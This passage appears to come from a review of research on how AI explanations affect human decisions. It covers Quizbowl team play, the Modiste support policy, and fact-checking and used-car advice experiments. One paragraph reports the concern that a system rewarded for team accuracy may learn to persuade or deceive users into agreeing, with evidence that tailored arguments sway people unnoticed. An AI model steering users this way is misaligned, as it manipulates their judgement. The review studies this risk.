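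Feng and Boyd-Graber also acknowledged that they had tested only one task and found it hard to adapt their equipment and incentives to another. They wanted to train one selector on experts and crowdworkers together, to see whether it learned to treat them differently, but Quizbowl was too hard for crowdworkers to compete against experts. They suggested letting the selector change the configuration partway through a question, which would require more data.

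### Who decides, and what to optimise

The human always made the final decision in these games, but Feng and Boyd-Graber doubted that this was always best. They wrote that a distracted, overloaded or hesitant player might do better with an AI "taking the wheel" when it is certain. A system by Gao and colleagues also learns from results, but it chooses whether the human or the AI makes each decision, whereas Feng and Boyd-Graber's selector chooses explanations. Autopilot falls between the two because it is a "soft" delegation that the player can refuse. Feng and Boyd-Graber recommended comparing selective explanation with fuller forms of delegation. Handing over control well is difficult even when people choose to do it, and Carroll reports that players in the 2026 tournament were often unsure whether to trust the AI or themselves.

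The researchers connected the study with AI alignment, which they described as the general problem of optimising human objectives. Machine learning usually optimises how well a system imitates or replaces a person. Feng's slides contrasted AIs that can do a task with AIs "that help me at the task". The selector is the second kind, since its reward is the whole team's score.

Feng and Boyd-Graber noted that they had optimised short-term accuracy and could instead have optimised what players learn over a longer period. The two goals can conflict, because a display that lets someone accept the right answer quickly may teach them little about the subject.

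Another risk is that a system rewarded for good decisions will learn to persuade, since people can raise their scores just by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right. In their preprint's ethics statement, Feng and Boyd-Graber conceded that one could equally well call their explanations persuasion or even deception, because the model and the explanation method jointly try to win the player's agreement. The published version omits this passage.

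Later work gives the concern some support. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI tailored its arguments to users' circumstances while its recommendation and evidence stayed the same. The share of people who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI. So people's opinions of an assistant may not show how strongly personalisation influences them.

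### Modiste

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), Bhatt, Chen and colleagues independently tested personalised support with a tool called Modiste. It selects what kind of help, if any, to give each person on each case. Unlike the Quizbowl system, Modiste can hide the AI's answer, and it did not choose among explanations of that answer.

Bhatt and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to learn and validate such a policy online for new decision-makers. In an appendix, they compare Modiste with ten earlier papers, many of which used data collected beforehand, only simulated people, or one policy for everyone. They omit the 2022 Quizbowl study, in which Feng and Boyd-Graber trained a separate selector for each player during play. Their claim to be first therefore looks mistaken, at least for policies that choose which explanations to show.

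The researchers tried Modiste on 80 people in two tasks. In one, 30 people named the animal in each of 100 pictures, with no help, with a label from a simulated AI model, or with the votes of earlier human annotators. The researchers distorted every picture except those of birds. They made the model right only about deer and cats, and the votes informative only about horses and frogs, so no single kind of help was best for every animal.

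The researchers compared two versions of Modiste against fixed kinds of help and against the majority vote of ten policies learned for earlier participants. One version used LinUCB. The other predicted a person's errors from the most similar earlier cases, and it did significantly better than every alternative (*p* < 0.001), including the majority policy. This is evidence that a program can learn from a person within 100 decisions, but the researchers had designed the task so that choosing between kinds of help would improve results.

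In the other task, which was closer to trivia, fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without an answer from a language model. The model was right about 87% to 91% of the time in three subjects but only 29% in mathematics. Both versions of Modiste did better than giving no help (*p* < 0.01), but neither did better on average than always showing the model's answer. Modiste learned to withhold the model's mathematics answers from many people, particularly those who were good at the subject.

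Personalisation thus helped when the best kind of help varied from case to case, but brought no average benefit when most people did best with the same help throughout. The Quizbowl results fit this pattern. The crowdworkers were much weaker than the AI and gained little from selection. The experts were about as accurate as the AI, and there were probably more subjects that they knew better than it did.

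These groups were small too, with five people per condition in the picture task and ten in the other. Bhatt and colleagues also compared performance over only the last ten decisions, which leaves out the losses from early experiments. The cumulative EW in the Quizbowl study was stricter in this respect because it included the questions on which the selector was still learning.

On the multiple-choice task, Modiste worked less well for people who relied on the AI unwisely. The researchers calculated how often each participant agreed with the AI when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. Those who did so more often had lower error rates (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions). Part of that correlation is automatic, since anyone who agrees with a right answer also answers correctly. Still, some participants recognised the problem, and one admitted to sometimes trusting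 the AI "too much, instead of thinking the answer through". Modiste could hide the AI's answer from such a person, while the Quizbowl selector could change only the explanations shown with it.

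## Wrong explanations: a fact-checking experiment and tournament records

The explanations in the Quizbowl studies were fragments, such as marked words, snippets and lists of answers. A large language model can write a whole paragraph defending its answer, which may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Feng, Boyd-Graber and five colleagues tested how such paragraphs affect people's judgement by having 80 crowdworkers decide whether claims were true or false (Si, Goyal and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, October 2023).

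The claims came from a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions with 16 people each. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim. The third saw a verdict and explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which was given the same passages. The fourth saw a contrastive explanation, in which GPT-3.5 generated one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The fifth saw both the passages and the kind of explanation shown to the third group.

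People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with an explanation and 2.53 with passages. On average, explanations therefore saved more than half the time without reducing accuracy, but the results differ greatly between the 78% of claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and the rest.

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
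|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

With only two possible answers, someone who is right 35% of the time has accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time. This measures over-reliance directly, whereas novices' early buzzing in the 2019 experiment was only indirect evidence of it. The explanations did not cause all of these errors, though, because GPT-3.5 tended to fail on hard claims, and people with no help got 51% of those wrong too.

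Si and colleagues also had no condition that showed the verdict without the explanation, so people may have followed the verdict and paid little attention to the argument. The 2019 experiment lacked this condition too. Anyone who copied GPT-3.5's verdicts would have scored 78%, more than the people who read its explanations.

Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of such cases). For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. *Fostering Appropriate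 Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on the wrong ones. A more capable model would presumably contradict itself less often, so people would lose the clue they used most.

### When passages are the better choice

Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when GPT-3.5 was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, explanations therefore come out ahead when

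0.08*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 70%. This sum is not in the paper, and it assumes that the accuracy rates in the table would stay fixed if the AI got better or worse. GPT-3.5's 78% is only a little above the line, which fits the near tie between the two conditions. When it had no passages to read, its verdicts were right just 59.5% of the time.

The threshold is rough because each condition had only 16 people. The 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points, and changing the gain by that much either way would move the threshold to 59% or 86%. Today's models are much more accurate. Carroll quotes Boyd-Graber as saying that computers now beat even good human players on raw accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same calculation puts explanations ahead by about 5 points. But if its rare mistakes were harder to spot than GPT-3.5's, the 35%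 would fall and the lead would shrink.

Si and colleagues suggested showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and showing the passages when the explanation is likely to be wrong, much like the choices the 2022 selector learned to make. In a second calculation, which is also not in the paper and makes the same assumption, a perfect selector would reach 0.78 × 87% + 0.22 × 54%, or about 80%.

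That is a modest improvement on 74%, given that it assumes a program that always detects GPT-3.5's errors. Such a program could reverse the wrong verdicts and get every claim right without any human. A real selector would have to estimate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, and its fallback would sometimes be poor. GPT-3.5 was less accurate when the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence (67.6%, against 80.4% when they had all of it), and people reading the passages also did worse in those cases.

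Showing people both the passages and the explanation did not solve the problem. They took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people with either one alone. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, less often than people who had only the passages.

A later experiment had more encouraging results for showing people evidence and explanations together. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, with two evidence documents a click away. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when an explanation defended the verdict and 35.5% when there was none, but the difference was not significant. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They had less to read than Si and colleagues' participants, and they chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so those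 who doubted the verdict didn't have to commit to the opposite answer.

### Arguments for both sides

Contrastive explanations reduced over-reliance. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's ordinary verdict was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. Since the verdicts were right 78% of the time, overall accuracy works out to about 69%, lower than with either passages or ordinary explanations.

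People most often chose the side they thought argued better (41.8% of their stated reasons), and GPT-3.5 could argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 correctly ranked Torre fifth when arguing against the claim, but ranked him third and cited Wikipedia when arguing for it. In another 26.9% of cases, GPT-3.5 failed to argue the side it was assigned, so both sides gave the same answer and people accepted it.

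The contrastive condition also hid GPT-3.5's verdict, so people may have relied on the verdict less just because they couldn't see it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the AI's answer visible. They gave high-school graduates entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation supporting the answer, 54.2% when they saw the answer alone and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. They also accepted more right answers with both arguments than with the answer alone (67.7% compared with 60.4%). So two-sided arguments seem to help somewhat even when the answer is visible. But with 25 people per condition, the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided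 explanations is only about one and a half times its standard error.

One-sided explanations don't always mislead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. They agreed with correct predictions more often, and they answered correctly more often when the prediction was wrong, though still less than half the time. An LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the question, while someone judging a claim about Joe Torre's wins has to find the facts elsewhere.

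### Experts who answer first

Boyd-Graber's group, this time without Feng, then studied people who knew their subject. The group held one Quizbowl tournament in person and another online in June 2025, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. *AI, Take the Wheel*, released in May 2026, analyses the records of 24 matches between teams drawn from 23 experienced players. Each team drafted two AI teammates from 16 agents, which entrants in an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%.

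A team that won a buzzer question earned a three-part bonus question. For each part, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and gave a final answer. In one part, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They said nitrogen, while one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The players kept nitrogen, which was correct.

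Recording the first answer lets the researchers see whether the agents corrected a team, misled it or made no difference. Si and colleagues could only compare people who had an explanation with other people who did not.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have reached only 77.6%, so the players were adding their own knowledge.

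The first figure probably understates what the players could do alone. Their first answers earned no points, so they had little reason to work hard on them, and no comparison group got a second try without AI help. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of people and machines. Of the bonus questions, 45% turned out to be harder for the humans and 11% were harder for the agents.

### Misled and missed

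The researchers defined two kinds of error:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of decisions in which a team changed its answer, among those where its first answer was right and at least one agent's answer was wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is the share in which a team kept its answer, among those where its first answer was wrong and the right one appeared somewhere in an agent's answer or explanation.

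Over-reliance was 1.7% and under-reliance was 3.9%. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's breakdown uses 666 and 998 decisions, which add up to more than the 1,440 the researchers say they recorded.

The 65% from the fact-checking experiment covers every wrong verdict, but the 1.7% leaves out teams that had no idea and accepted a wrong answer from an agent, so comparing the two doesn't show that experts are almost immune. The omitted cases must have happened often, because teams without a confident answer of their own adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in only 73.4% of those cases. Teams that started with the right answer also nearly always had at least one agent that agreed with them. In the 62 decisions where neither agent did, they gave up the right answer 12.9% of the time.

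Under-reliance was also uneven. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer kept it 16.9% of the time when an agent had the right one, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Across both groups, the rate was 64.5% when one agent was right and the other agreed with the team's wrong answer. That rate is based on only 31 decisions, but they account for about half of all the missed opportunities.

The researchers call this confirmation bias, but it may just have been a sensible choice that turned out wrong. If their breakdown is right, there were at least 183 decisions in which the team was right, one agent agreed and the other did not. A team that always followed the two-to-one majority would have been right in about 86% of these split decisions.

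The two studies differ in too many ways to say why the experts did better. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers worked alone on unfamiliar topics, with GPT-3.5, and saw the explanation before making up their minds. The Quizbowl players were experts who could talk to each other, had two newer agents to compare, and committed to an answer first. Committing first could help by giving people something to test an explanation against, but it could also make them stubborn when they are wrong. To test its effect, researchers would have to randomize whether people answer before or after seeing the explanation, using the same kind of people and the same AI.

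### Muting an agent

On the buzzer questions, the agents could answer without their team's approval, and a team could stop them only by muting them. After the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game. A muted agent still gave suggestions on bonus questions, so a team that distrusted its timing could still use its knowledge.

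Teams based these decisions mainly on how accurate the agent had recently been. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their agents always active, and that these teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of their muting decisions came later than the ideal moment. These are estimates because nobody knows whether a human would have answered a question that an agent had already spoiled.

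### What made an explanation persuasive

The researchers also measured 57 features of the agents' explanations, such as length and hedging. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right and which of two explanations a team would choose. The best predictor of a right answer was a rating by another model, GPT-4o, of how well the explanation showed an understanding of what the question asked (76% accuracy). The best predictor of the teams' choices was whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), followed by its similarity to the wording of the question (66%). Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both.

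This suggests that teams trusted explanations for superficial reasons, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. GPT-4o may have been able to answer many of the questions itself, so it could have rated an explanation highly because the answer was right. The players needed the agents because they often didn't know the answers.

Explanations that cited specific clues were also associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching. This does not show that adding citations would help, because the explanations were not randomly assigned. Agents that cite clues may be better at answering, and clues may be easier to cite on easy questions. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend experiments that randomly vary confidence scores and explanations, as Feng and Boyd-Graber did with explanations in 2019.

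### A randomised test with used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a similar experiment in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them based on the photographs and written specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right exactly 75% of the time. They randomly decided who would see explanations, and who would see separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone.

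Agreement between the separate verdicts persuaded people here too. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised people's acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so people could not use agreement to judge whether to trust it. The Quizbowl teams had better grounds for trusting agreement, since their agents were separate systems, often built on different models.

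Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, but they did not detectably help people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted right advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI had been less reliable than the people using it, following it more often could have made their decisions worse.

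The car buyers never learned whether the advice had been right, but the Quizbowl teams got feedback as they played. Over the tournament, the rate at which teams chose the right agent when the two agents disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.
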